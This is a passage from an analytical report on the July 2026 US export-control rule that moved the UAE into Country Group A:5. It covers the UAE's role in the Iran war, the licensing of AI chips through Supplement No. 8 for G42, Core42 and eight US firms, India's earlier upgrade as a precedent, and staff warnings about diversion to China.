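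The UAE was more direct about its contacts with Israel. After Israel announced that Netanyahu had secretly visited the UAE during the war, an Emirati report denied both the visit and that the country had received any Israeli military delegation, according to WNYC's *United Arab Emirates denies Netanyahu secretly visited during the Iran war*. A day before Israel's announcement, Huckabee had revealed that Israel had sent people to the UAE to operate Iron Dome. Emirati denials are therefore weak evidence. The UAE also had a reason to issue them, because it was trying to convince nervous investors that it was still a safe place to do business.

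Iran has repeatedly accused the UAE of joining the US-Israeli campaign. Six days after the chip rule, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV described the UAE as having stood "shoulder-to-shoulder with Trump during the aggression" (*US 'rewards' UAE with expanded AI access*, 2026). Press TV gave much the same explanation for the UAE's access to the chips as the American newspapers did, but meant it as an accusation.

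Iranian state media also had reasons to play down the conflict. In June Press TV relayed a report that senior Iranian and Emirati security officials had met in person for the first time since the war began (*Iran, UAE officials hold first 'face-to-face meeting' since war*, 2026). On August 18 the UAE reported that Iran had fired two ballistic missiles toward it. Both fell into the sea, and the UAE's defense ministry said Iran had been aiming at shipping, according to Pavithran in Gulf News. Press TV called the reports unfounded and suggested a "Zionist false flag" (*Reports of Iranian missile attack on UAE unfounded*, 2026).

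### A war the UAE did not start

The Emiratis "made it clear early on that they didn't want this war", Hellyer said. Iran still hit airports, oil and gas facilities and data centers in the UAE, and by April 1 the stock markets of Dubai and Abu Dhabi had lost around $120 billion, according to Torre News.

American decisions sometimes increased the danger to the UAE. In May the US Navy launched an operation to break Iran's hold on the strait, and Iran then attacked the Emirati oil port of Fujairah. Later that month a drone fired from Iraq, where pro-Iranian militias are active, hit near the UAE's nuclear power plant.

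By then the UAE was trying to end the war. On a call in May, its president and other regional leaders urged Trump to make a peace deal with Iran. After the June agreement took effect, the UAE, unlike other Gulf states, reported no further attacks for a time. But the agreement collapsed. On July 12, two days after the chip rule, the UAE told residents to take shelter because Iran had again fired missiles and drones at the country (Reynolds, *UAE issues missile alert and urges residents to seek shelter*, 2026). The attack never reached Emirati territory, according to Nukta. Six days later the UAE's foreign ministry called for an immediate end to the fighting and a return to negotiations, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

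The chip decision did not lead the UAE to support the war again. On August 1 RFE/RL's *UAE Seeks To Ease Tensions With Iran* reported that the UAE was keeping channels open to Tehran while strengthening its military ties with the United States and Israel. In November Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, told a security conference in Bahrain that the UAE hoped Qatar's mediation would prevent further fighting between the United States and Iran (Naharnet, *United Arab Emirates says military solutions offer no quick off-ramps*, 2026).

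The United States may have widened the UAE's access to chips as much to keep the country on its side as to reward it. The UAE had helped the United States in the spring, but it had not wanted the war, had suffered heavily from it, and by July was pressing for peace. Leber and colleagues described Emirati leaders as increasingly frustrated with Washington, and they found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments in exchange for the chips.

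### What else the United States gave

The United States let the UAE buy weapons as well as chips during the war. On May 1 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared an emergency to let more than $8.6 billion in arms sales to four countries skip the usual review by Congress. The UAE's share was only $147.6 million, for APKWS, a system that turns unguided rockets into precision weapons. Qatar got about $5 billion, mostly for Patriot air defense, Kuwait $2.5 billion and Israel $992.4 million, according to Dawn's *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026).

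These sums were not proportional to how much each country fought. Qatar got more than 30 times as much as the UAE, although there are no reports that Qatar attacked Iran. The State Department was probably responding to how badly each country needed weapons and air defense supplies.

The administration approved about $7 billion in weapons for the UAE, including $5.6 billion for Patriot PAC-3 missiles, in deals that the State Department did not have to announce, the Journal reported. The approval came on the same day that Washington announced more than $16.5 billion in sales to three Middle Eastern countries. Senior US officials said the extra arms would deter Iran and protect energy and economic sites without drawing the UAE deeper into offensive operations (Middle East Online, *US approves $7 billion more in weapons for UAE*).

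Like the chip decision, the weapons approvals gave the UAE permission to buy. The UAE obviously needed the weapons because it was under missile attack. Chips did nothing for its air defense, so the chip decision needs another explanation, such as gratitude, the AI agreement of 2025 or the business interests involved.

### How the other Gulf states behaved

Saudi Arabia is the most useful comparison, because it received the same chip authorization as the UAE in November 2025 but got no upgrade in July. Reports differ on its part in the war. In May the Journal reported that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had refused to join coordinated military action and that the Saudis preferred diplomacy. In July, however, The Jerusalem Post's *Bahrain, Kuwait secretly sent fighter jets to strike Iran this month* cited a Journal report that Saudi Arabia had joined the UAE in striking Iran earlier in the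 war and was now reassessing its position. Both reports could be true if the Saudis struck a few times but refused to commit to a joint campaign.

In July, after months of Iranian attacks, Bahrain and Kuwait sent jets to bomb drone and missile depots in Iran for the first time. Neither government commented on the report of the raids, according to Israel National News. It is unclear whether the raids came before or after the chip rule. Qatar and Oman, which had long tried to balance between Iran and the West, showed little willingness to confront Tehran and acted as mediators.

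The UAE therefore stood out among the Gulf states, especially in the spring. It seems to have fought earlier and more often than its neighbors. It also moved closer to the United States in April, when it left OPEC, the Saudi-led oil producers' group, and promised to deepen its security ties with Washington and Israel. These differences make the war a plausible reason why Washington upgraded the UAE and not Saudi Arabia, but they do not explain why Israel, which fought far more than any Gulf state, did not get the same export status.

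## What the rule of July 10, 2026 changed

The UAE's higher export status mainly makes it easier to send the country drones, military parts, satellites and some industrial equipment. Permission to receive AI chips without a license comes instead from Supplement No. 8, a list of approved recipients that BIS added to the regulations. A company in the UAE that is not on the list still needs a license for AI chips.

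### Drones and missiles

Now that the UAE is out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, exporters can use more license exceptions there, including those for temporary exports, government users, software, and aircraft and ships. For example, a US company's employees can take equipment controlled for missile technology reasons to the UAE as tools for their own work, according to the law firm Covington.

Recipients do not have to be on Supplement No. 8 to benefit from these exceptions. Private users in the UAE may now qualify for some exceptions other than STA, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. Squire Patton Boggs therefore went too far in writing that an unlisted company there "gains nothing from the reclassification".

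Leaving D:4 also ended two restrictions on missile work. The EAR had restricted exports for use in Emirati rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers, or with an unknown range and payload, and had limited what "US persons", such as American engineers, could do to support missile projects in the UAE. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* explains that controls on particular items and some other end-use controls can still apply. BIS's announcement that the change would "eliminate restrictions on support for the UAE's unmanned aerial vehicle programs" is therefore a little too broad.

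The easing for drones is the part of the rule most obviously connected to the war. The UAE had faced more than 2,000 Iranian drones by early May, and American companies can now help it build its own drones with fewer licenses.

The change probably also makes it easier to sell hacking and surveillance tools to the Emirati government. One license exception covers "cybersecurity items", which include intrusion software and network surveillance tools, but exporters could not use it for government users in any Group D country. Squire Patton Boggs and Covington both say that UAE government bodies now appear to qualify. Squire Patton Boggs adds that BIS had not drawn attention to this.

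### What Group A:5 adds

The US government trusts most of the countries in A:5 at the country level, so exporters who meet STA's conditions can use it for recipients anywhere in those countries. BIS attached a footnote to the UAE's entry that lets exporters use STA there only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on Supplement No. 8 with approval for STA.

Squire Patton Boggs links this unusual arrangement to the UAE's absence from all four main international export control groups, which cover conventional arms, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear goods. BIS therefore vets individual recipients instead of trusting the whole country.

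The announcement promised easier access to military items, commercial satellites and spacecraft, and equipment for oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power. In the Federal Register, BIS also mentioned advanced semiconductor packaging, in which manufacturers combine finished chips into a working unit. In practice, the UAE will get less than the list suggests.

The military items covered by the rule are those that the Commerce Department controls, many of them parts and components. The State Department licenses most weapons under separate regulations, which the rule does not change. For example, the rule does not make it easier to export the Patriot missiles that the UAE bought during the war.

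STA has strict limits even for military goods under Commerce's control. They appear in eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations:

- Exporters cannot use STA for major defense equipment if the contract includes more than $25 million of it.
- Complete military vehicles, ships, submarines and aircraft do not qualify until BIS has approved them for STA in a separate procedure.
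- Every party to a sale of military items must already have appeared on an approved US license or similar authorization.
- Drones under missile controls qualify only if they cannot carry 500 kilograms or more over a distance of 300 kilometers or more.

The Emirati armed forces will therefore probably benefit most when they buy spare parts, components and smaller drones.

The rule's effect on satellites is similarly limited. The UAE government can now receive some satellites and parts under STA, but Greenberg Traurig found that BIS had not publicly approved any of the country's commercial space companies. Private and state-owned satellite operators still need licenses, and the State Department, rather than BIS, controls many space items.

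The promise about energy is even weaker, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations from the Emirati government's approval. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reported that the government could get technology for oil and gas production without a license, but the state oil company, ADNOC, produces Abu Dhabi's oil. Unless another exception fits, an American supplier still needs a license to send ADNOC the controlled equipment that BIS cited when promoting the rule. The same is probably true of the state companies that run the country's nuclear and desalination plants.

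Exporters who can use STA do not have to wait for a license, but they must tell the recipient each item's classification under the EAR, obtain a written statement in which the recipient accepts the conditions, give notice with each shipment, and keep records. Governments of countries in A:5 do not have to sign the statement.

### Why AI chips still need a license

BIS had to take extra steps to keep its chip controls in place after moving the UAE to A:5. It used one method for the most powerful chips and another for a less powerful category of controlled chips.

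For the less powerful category, the EAR required a license for countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. The upgrade would have ended the requirement for the UAE. BIS prevented this by rewriting the provision to name the UAE, with an exception for approved recipients listed in Supplement No. 8.

For the most powerful chips, BIS could rely on the worldwide license requirement already in the regulations, as eCFR's *Regional stability* shows. That requirement comes from the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which BIS had not formally withdrawn by July, according to Covington. BIS wrote that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, except for approved recipients.

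The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS explained this policy only in the introduction to the rule and did not amend the provision on the most powerful chips. The Trump administration has therefore upgraded the UAE's export status but still controls chip sales to it through a remaining part of a Biden rule that the administration rejected. This may last for some time, since Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

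The UAE therefore gets worse treatment on chips than other A:5 countries. A start-up in Dubai needs a license to buy an advanced AI server that a similar start-up in Paris can buy without one. A Chinese company's subsidiary would need a license in either city, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

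Israel is in A:6, a less favored list than A:5, but under BIS's policy A:6 status is enough for ordinary Israeli buyers to get chips without a license. So UAE companies have less freedom to buy chips than Israeli companies do, even though the UAE now has a higher general status.

### Who is on Supplement No. 8

The Supplement has three classes of recipients, with different rights.

**Government agencies** may receive chips without a license and other eligible goods under STA. BIS specifically included the defense ministry and the armed forces, but excluded state-owned corporations, contractors, and organizations that receive government grants. BIS did not state in the rule whether "government agencies of the UAE" includes the governments of the seven emirates, such as Dubai's, or only the federal government.

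**G42 and Core42** may receive chips without a license but cannot use STA. Their approval will expire on April 6, 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS decides otherwise. BIS also named G42 Cloud Technology but did not extend the approval to all of G42's subsidiaries. G42's data center company, Khazna, is not on the list, so it would apparently need a license to receive the chips itself.

**Eight US companies** may receive chips without a license and use STA: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The approval covers their subsidiaries and has no expiry date. BIS said STA would let them import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for data centers in the UAE.

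The difference over STA also affects investment in the United States. Approval for STA can spare a foreign investor some mandatory filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews deals for security risks. Skadden wrote that companies added to the Supplement would have fewer filings to make. Morgan Lewis wrote, more precisely, that the relief depends on approval for STA, so for now the UAE government could benefit but G42 and Core42 could not.

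For the companies' AI business, the chip exemption matters far more than STA. Under the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applicants for a chip license must submit a purchase order or similar contract, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity in it. These rules don't apply to buyers listed in the Supplement, and BIS set no limit on how many chips they may receive. The Supplement also doesn't repeat the security and reporting requirements that came with G42's authorization of November 2025, although G42 may still have obligations under that authorization or unpublished agreements.

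According to Covington, approved recipients are still subject to part 744 of the EAR, which contains the controls on end users and end uses. For example, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a buyer will use the chips to train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

### How other companies can apply

A company in the UAE, including a US company operating there, can ask BIS to add it to the list by requesting an "advisory opinion". The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide whether to approve the company for chips, STA or both, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS has five more days to tell the company.

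A decision in 30 days would be fast, since chip licenses can take months. It would also matter more than a license decision, because an approved company can keep buying without asking again. Yet BIS gave the Defense Department no role in these decisions. By contrast, when someone asks BIS to make a type of military aircraft or vehicle eligible for STA, the Commerce, Defense and State Departments all review the request.

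BIS said it would decide requests for STA case by case, considering US national security, US foreign policy and the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". It did not repeat these criteria in its passage on chips, though it will presumably use similar ones. Greenberg Traurig noted that BIS had not explained what applicants should submit.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* shows that BIS had added nobody to the published list as of August 26, 2026, almost seven weeks after the rule took effect. BIS had not necessarily refused anyone, since a company would first have had to prepare a request and wait for an answer.

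BIS's promise to look favorably on license applications involving MGX covers semiconductors and servers. Morgan Lewis points out that the promise is not an authorization. MGX's suppliers still have to apply, and BIS could refuse, though the suppliers have good reason to expect approval.

### One server and one camera

Suppose a US company wants to send the same AI server to six recipients in the UAE. The server contains Nvidia's most powerful chips, which makes the whole machine an advanced computing item, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026).

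The company also wants to send each recipient a thermal camera, which detects heat and can spot an intruder in the dark. The US Department of Energy gives the example of a $5,400 security camera made by FLIR that falls under export controls. Its resolution is 320 by 240 pixels, far below that of an ordinary phone camera.

Before July 10, the exporter would normally have needed a license for each of these shipments. The table shows how the new rule treats them, assuming that each recipient will use the equipment itself, that no other license exception applies, and that the shipment raises no other concern under part 744.

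| Recipient in the UAE | AI server | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Defense ministry | No license | Apparently needs a license, despite approval for STA |
| Core42 | No license while its approval lasts | Needs a license |
| Microsoft subsidiary | No license | No license if the exporter meets STA's conditions |
| MGX | Needs a license; BIS intends to review it favorably | Needs a license; BIS made no promise about cameras |
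| State-owned corporation, such as ADNOC | Needs a license | Needs a license |
| Unlisted Dubai cloud firm | Needs a license | Needs a license |

Core42 can receive the most advanced AI servers without a license, but it needs a license for a security camera to guard them. Microsoft can receive both without a license because BIS approved it for STA as well as for chips.

Exporters appear to need a license to send certain cameras to the defense ministry, even though BIS approved it for "full use" of STA. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras* requires a license to send these cameras to a "military end-user" in any country outside Country Group A:1, which consists of most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. BIS put the UAE in A:5 only, and STA cannot override the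 camera restriction because it belongs to part 744. A civilian ministry could receive the cameras under STA, but the national police could not, because the regulation counts them as a military end user.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) gives two reasons for exempting the armed forces of A:1 countries. BIS had approved thousands of applications for these countries over the previous decade and refused none. Thermal cameras had also become ordinary commercial products. Manufacturers in China and elsewhere sold them widely, and many buildings used them during the pandemic to check visitors for fever. The argument about availability applies equally to the UAE. BIS may have kept the restriction on Emirati forces deliberately, or it may have overlooked it when writing the July rule.

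If Core42 later sold its server to the Dubai cloud firm, the sale would be an in-country transfer and would need a license. The Dubai firm could, however, import the server on behalf of the defense ministry, because intermediaries in a delivery do not need approval and only the ultimate consignee and the end users have to be on the Supplement.

### Common misdescriptions

BIS gave G42 and Core42 free access to buy chips. Aleria, the other Emirati AI company with a large Nvidia deal, was not on the list of approved companies in July or in late August. Some coverage implied that the whole country had this access. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* summarized the decision as giving "UAE AI companies free access to buy chips". Freifeld described the rule more accurately for Reuters on the day it came out, reporting that the access was limited to the government and "approved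 companies".

Some of the press described military goods and satellites as "license-free", a term that also appears in BIS's own announcement. It fits the chips fairly well, since an approved recipient needs neither a license nor a license exception for them. It is more misleading for goods under STA, because the exporter has to meet conditions.

### BIS's estimate of the effect

BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year. It calculated that this would save exporters 25 hours of paperwork and $950.

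These figures are a poor guide to the rule's importance. BIS attributed the reduction to the additional license exceptions, so the estimate may not include chip licenses. Even if it does, the number of applications does not show how large they are, and a single chip license can cover a huge order.

BIS's figures do not show that exporters will have less paperwork. BIS assumes that a license application takes about half an hour to submit, while a submission involving a license exception takes an hour and a half on average. It expected the paperwork for exceptions to increase. Exporters mainly gain speed and certainty, and BIS did not put a value on either.

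BIS also classified the rule as "not significant" under Executive Order 12866, a 1993 order on how the White House reviews new regulations. Under the order, a rule is significant if, among other things, it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or raises novel policy issues. The July rule would seem to qualify on both grounds, because it could bring in billions of dollars of chip sales and it created a new kind of A:5 membership. BIS did not explain the classification. It had classified its 2024 rule on thermal cameras as significant.

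## How wartime support entered the decision

The UAE's support in the war was the only official reason for the July rule that did not already exist in November 2025, when the Commerce Department let G42 buy a limited number of chips under security conditions. The UAE was by then a US defense partner, a major trading partner and a party to the AI framework. The war is therefore an obvious possible reason for the change in policy.

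### The reasons BIS gave

BIS gave its reasons in two documents on July 10, a press release and the introduction to the rule. The table shows what BIS used each reason to justify.

| Reason | Press release | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Major Defense Partner status | Higher export status | Background to all the changes |
| Support in Operation Epic Fury | Higher export status | Background to all the changes |
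| Decades of cooperation against Iran | Not mentioned | Background to all the changes |
| Trade with the United States | Not mentioned | Background to all the changes |
| Investment in the United States | Mentioned alongside the chips | Background to all the changes |
| Efforts to prevent diversion | Higher export status | All the changes |
| May 2025 AI framework | Chip exemption | Chip exemption |

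"Major Defense Partner" is a US designation for close military cooperation without a treaty alliance. The UAE received it in September 2024, when the two governments also agreed to expand their defense trade and make it easier for their forces to operate together.

BIS opened the press release by announcing the upgrade "in recognition of" this designation and of the UAE's support for US interests, "including Operation Epic Fury". It did not mention the chips until the third paragraph, which begins "In addition". There it described the exemption as "consistent with" the May 2025 framework and did not mention the war. It also wrote that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

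BIS mentioned the war in only one sentence in the Federal Register. It said that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury" but did not describe the role. That wording could cover air defense, bases or bombing. BIS may have kept it vague because the UAE had never acknowledged its airstrikes.

Unlike the press release, the rule gives little reason to think that BIS treated the war and the chips separately. BIS listed the UAE's removal from Group D, its addition to A:5 and the new chip arrangements together, and justified all three by citing the "close U.S.-UAE military and commercial partnership" and the country's commitment to export controls. The phrase "in recognition of" appears in the rule too, but there it refers to export controls rather than the war.

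Because the documents gave several reasons for the change, accounts of it differed. Semafor attributed the change to the war and trade. In the Bloomberg article *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*, Eastland and King put the UAE's efforts to protect American technology first and the war second. The law firm Skadden summarized BIS's rationale as the defense partnership, trade and the AI framework, and left out the war.

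### Were the chips a reward?

According to BIS, the UAE's higher status was partly a reward for wartime help, while the chips followed from an earlier deal. Newspapers that called the chips a reward went further than BIS did. They may still have been right, because the earlier deal does not fully explain the chips.

The July decision could be "consistent with" the May 2025 framework even if the framework did not require it. Neither government had announced in May 2025 that Emirati buyers would stop needing licenses. For 14 months US officials carried out the framework by issuing licenses, and almost four weeks into the war the State Department was still offering chips subject to security conditions. The framework explains why the United States was willing to sell the UAE large numbers of chips, but not why BIS stopped requiring licenses for approved buyers in July.

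Other factors besides the war could have changed policy between March and July. G42 had reportedly offered to become a US company, and BIS included a deadline for doing so in the rule, although it did not list the offer among its reasons. Officials may also have been tired of arguing about licenses. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new arrangement would leave no room for debate within the administration. Each license application had given skeptical officials another chance to object, and the rule removed most of those chances. Officials who already wanted to end the dispute may have seen the war as a convenient opportunity to do so.

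The war could also have led to the chip exemption indirectly, even if nobody intended it as thanks. Taking the UAE out of D:4 meant that officials had to decide what to do about chips, and they could have taken it out in gratitude for its wartime help.

BIS also described the upgrade partly as preparation for the future. It wrote that easier access to controlled goods would "better equip the UAE defense establishment" to support US interests in the region.

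### How the UAE made its case

Well before the war, the United States began assessing whether it could trust G42. In 2023 the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades at the agency, to Abu Dhabi to evaluate the company and Sheikh Tahnoon. The Wall Street Journal revealed the mission on July 18, 2026, eight days after the chip rule. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Journal's report, Gannon worked under diplomatic cover at the US embassy and examined G42's leadership, technology partners and security practices.

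Emirati officials gradually came to learn from Gannon what Washington wanted G42 to change. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* reports that when US intelligence found possible problems with the company's Chinese ties, he gave the Emiratis quiet hints so they could address the problems. G42's break with Huawei and Sheikh Tahnoon's agreement to outside checks helped make Microsoft's 2024 investment possible.

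The hints probably helped G42 improve, since a company can more easily fix a problem it knows about. But they also gave G42 some idea of what US intelligence could see, and a company with that knowledge could fix only the problems Washington had noticed. Policymakers in Washington disagreed about the approach at the time. Gannon has since left the CIA and now helps connect American companies with Emirati officials. Neither the Post nor NDTV accuses him of wrongdoing.

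The mission took place years before there was any wartime help to reward, and much of the lobbying also came before that help. Sheikh Tahnoon visited the White House on March 18, 2025, two months before the AI framework. A few weeks later, Adamson (2025), in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, warned the administration about "mounting Emirati courtship" for chips. That autumn, G42 was still arguing mainly that it could keep the chips safe.

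After the war began, Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials took their case directly to the White House, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the Journal's July 14 article. The Post does not give a date or name the officials who received them. Going to the White House mattered because the Commerce Department had held up G42's licenses in 2025, and the president and his advisers could weigh the UAE's usefulness in the war against the security concerns behind the delay.

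By late March, within a month of the war's start, an American official had publicly linked the war to the AI partnership. Combs (2026), in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*, reported remarks that Jacob Helberg of the State Department made shortly before the March meeting on export controls. Helberg said that current events made the two countries' work on AI "even more meaningful", and he praised the "courage" the Emiratis had shown under attack. In February, before the war, he had praised G42 for its security plans.

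### India's example

When Emirati officials approached the White House, they cited India as a country that had gained trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner. The two countries waited similar lengths of time. The United States gave India the designation in June 2016 and moved it to A:5 on August 3, 2018, almost 26 months later, while the UAE waited about 22 months.

BIS gave the designation as a reason, writing in the Federal Register (2018) that the move "befits India's status as a Major Defense Partner". In the same sentence, it also cited India's membership in three of the four main international export control groups, a reason the UAE could not offer.

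India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons in January 2018. It had not joined the fourth export control regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The designation alone had not been enough for BIS to move India up in 2016. BIS did so about six months after India joined the Australia Group, in a rule whose title named India's Wassenaar membership.

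Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of the four groups. India's case is therefore a poor precedent for the most unusual part of the UAE's upgrade. Other countries outside the groups can now cite the UAE if they ask for A:5 status.

Membership in these groups is an imperfect test of whether a country can be trusted with AI chips. A country that joins has persuaded other governments to accept it, but the groups were built around weapons and the goods used to make them, so it may not have shown that it can secure a large data center. For the UAE, BIS relied on its own judgment, calling the country "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and noting that a US export control officer stationed there works with local authorities against illicit buying networks. Morrison Foerster read this to mean that BIS thought these arrangements reduced the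 danger of diversion.

BIS also made up for some of the difference by limiting STA in the UAE to approved recipients, a restriction it had not placed on India, which is in the same group.

Membership in A:5 gained a further benefit after India joined in 2018. At that time, BIS did not yet restrict AI chips by country group, so the benefit applied to other sensitive goods. From October 2023, membership also exempted a country from the new chip license requirement. An Emirati official who asked in 2026 for the same treatment as India was, in effect, also asking for chips without licenses.

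BIS justified India's move to a more favorable export-control group by citing a long-term partnership and India's progress on export controls, not any fighting alongside the United States. The UAE could have made the same case at any time after September 2024, and one of its officials was already complaining about the country's group that year, but the war gave the UAE a better opportunity to ask.

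### Warnings from Commerce Department staff

Politico reported on July 22 that staff had warned of major security risks and that the White House "went ahead anyway". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited the article in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August. She wrote that the administration had overruled the department's career staff, its permanent civil servants, to put the UAE in A:5, and that staff had warned that the technology could be diverted to China.

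Warren did not name the staff, quote their advice or explain how Politico had learned of it. She asked Lutnick whether the Commerce Department had analyzed the risks before making the change, and requested copies of any analysis. She also asked whether the Departments of State, Defense and Energy had taken part, and whether any agency had raised concerns. Her questions suggest that she had not seen an analysis as of early August. BIS did not publish one with the rule. The Commerce Department did not respond to questions from Reuters and Bloomberg about the rule when it came out, before Politico published its article.

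The account is plausible because it fits the long dispute over G42's licenses and the UAE's decision to go to the White House. In November, some former Commerce officials described "chaos" during Lutnick's tenure and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Their statements make it easier to believe that the department's leaders ignored warnings about the UAE, but do not confirm it.

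Even if the account is accurate, the staff may have been wrong. Export control specialists are supposed to worry about diversion, and a president may decide that an alliance is worth the risk. The warnings matter more for interpreting the rule, because BIS justified every part of it with the UAE's commitment to protecting sensitive technology. If the agency's own specialists thought the technology might reach China, that justification reflected political leaders' views more than theirs.

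### Why the public had no say

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a US agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the final version takes effect. Congress exempted export controls from these steps in section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS relied on that exemption. The rule became available for public inspection at 11:15 a.m. on July 10 and took effect the same day, four days before its formal publication.

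BIS had not asked for comments on India's upgrade either, but it had to explain more than it did for the UAE, where it needed only to cite the Export Control Reform Act. President Trump signed that act ten days after the India rule came out, so for India BIS invoked an older exemption for military and foreign affairs and argued that a delay would undermine the foreign policy aims of the change.

The government has a good reason to tighten export controls without notice, because exporters could otherwise rush goods out before the restriction begins. That reason does not apply to loosening them. BIS could have invited comments on the UAE rule voluntarily. Exporters might then have asked why the defense ministry appears to need licenses for thermal cameras despite its approval for STA, and critics could have pressed BIS on why it trusted a country outside all four export control groups.

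The White House's Office of Management and Budget also reviewed the India rule, because BIS had classified it as a "significant regulatory action". BIS classified the UAE rule as not significant, which normally exempts a rule from that review. The UAE's upgrade thus seems to have received less formal scrutiny than India's, even though India was in three export control groups and the UAE was in none.

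Eastland and King noted that BIS announced the change while Congress was considering bills to tighten controls on AI chips, and that the White House and the chip industry opposed those bills. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was due before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, four days after the rule took effect.

### Does loyalty in war make a data center secure?

The UAE took risks in the war, and Iranian attacks killed people there and damaged its economy. If Washington gave such a partner nothing, other governments would have less reason to help next time. Leber and colleagues, who criticize the rule, think officials probably saw it as both a reward for "a close and vocal supporter" and a way to revive stalled AI investments. They add that officials may have hoped to keep influence over an important swing state while other US partnerships in the region, especially with Israel,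 were under strain.

Supporters of cooperation with G42 had argued similarly before the war that Abu Dhabi would move toward Beijing if the United States shut the UAE out. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Cerebras, welcomed the rule as a way to keep "those who support our values" within the American "technology ecosystem". Feldman has an interest in the outcome because G42 has sought to buy chips from his company. Huawei's offer to the UAE in 2025 was small, which suggests that the danger of losing the country to China was modest.

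A better argument for trusting the UAE is that it depends on the United States. It needs American Patriot missiles to shoot down Iranian ones, and it would put that protection at risk if Washington caught it passing chips to China. This gives the Emirati government a strong incentive to keep its promises, whether or not it feels any loyalty. The war made this dependence much more obvious.

An incentive to keep those promises does not show that the UAE is able to keep them, and Michael Sobolik's objection is strongest on this point. Sobolik, the Hudson Institute analyst quoted by the Journal, accepted that the UAE had been a great partner but doubted that this showed "the capability to keep a data center secure". A hacker, a bribed technician or a customer with false papers could get around a data center's controls without the government's permission. Answering Sobolik would take outside audits,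 attempts by hired experts to break in, and reliable logs of who used the computers, rather than a war record.

BIS's remarks about Emirati export controls do not address his point either, because they concern the movement of goods and technology into, out of and through the country. Good customs officers can stop someone from shipping servers out of Dubai, but they cannot see who is using the servers over the internet.

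David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the war as evidence of security. He argued in March that Iran would probably not be bombing the UAE's data centers if they were serving China, Combs reported. The argument is weak. Iran had plenty of reasons to hit data centers in a country allied with its enemy, and it may not have known or cared who their customers were. Amazon's servers in the UAE had been offline since early March, according to Leber and colleagues, and an attack on an American company's servers is not evidence of who G42's customers are. The UAE can also do business with China while being an enemy of Iran. Leber and colleagues found that it had offered no visible concessions on its relationship with Beijing in return for the rule.

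Core42 maintains that the change will improve security. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also disputed commentary on the decision that he considered inaccurate. He has a reasonable argument, because a company with a valuable place on Supplement No. 8 has a reason to avoid losing it. But this incentive works only if the US government can detect a breach, and Leber and colleagues think it can now see less of what happens in the Gulf.

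The rule could also harm the United States even if every chip stayed secure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who served in both the Trump and Biden administrations, warned that sales to the UAE would worsen the US shortage of AI chips and slow the construction of US data centers. BIS evidently anticipated this complaint, writing that the UAE would get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it did not explain how.

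BIS could have rewarded the UAE and still addressed much of Sobolik's objection by making the security and reporting requirements in G42's November license a condition of staying on Supplement No. 8. G42 would still have avoided the wait for individual licenses, and the rule would have given BIS a way to check how the company was protecting the chips.

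## Investment pledges and the Trump family's crypto business as other explanations

In March 2025, well before it helped in the war, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. Two months earlier, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy almost half of the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. BIS cited Emirati investment when it changed the rules in July 2026, but it did not mention the crypto deal, which some critics believe was the real reason for the change.

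### The $1.4 trillion pledge

Sheikh Tahnoon told President Trump about the pledge in person at the White House, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). EconoTimes (2026) reports that the White House describes it as a ten-year commitment covering AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and other sectors. That would average $140 billion a year.

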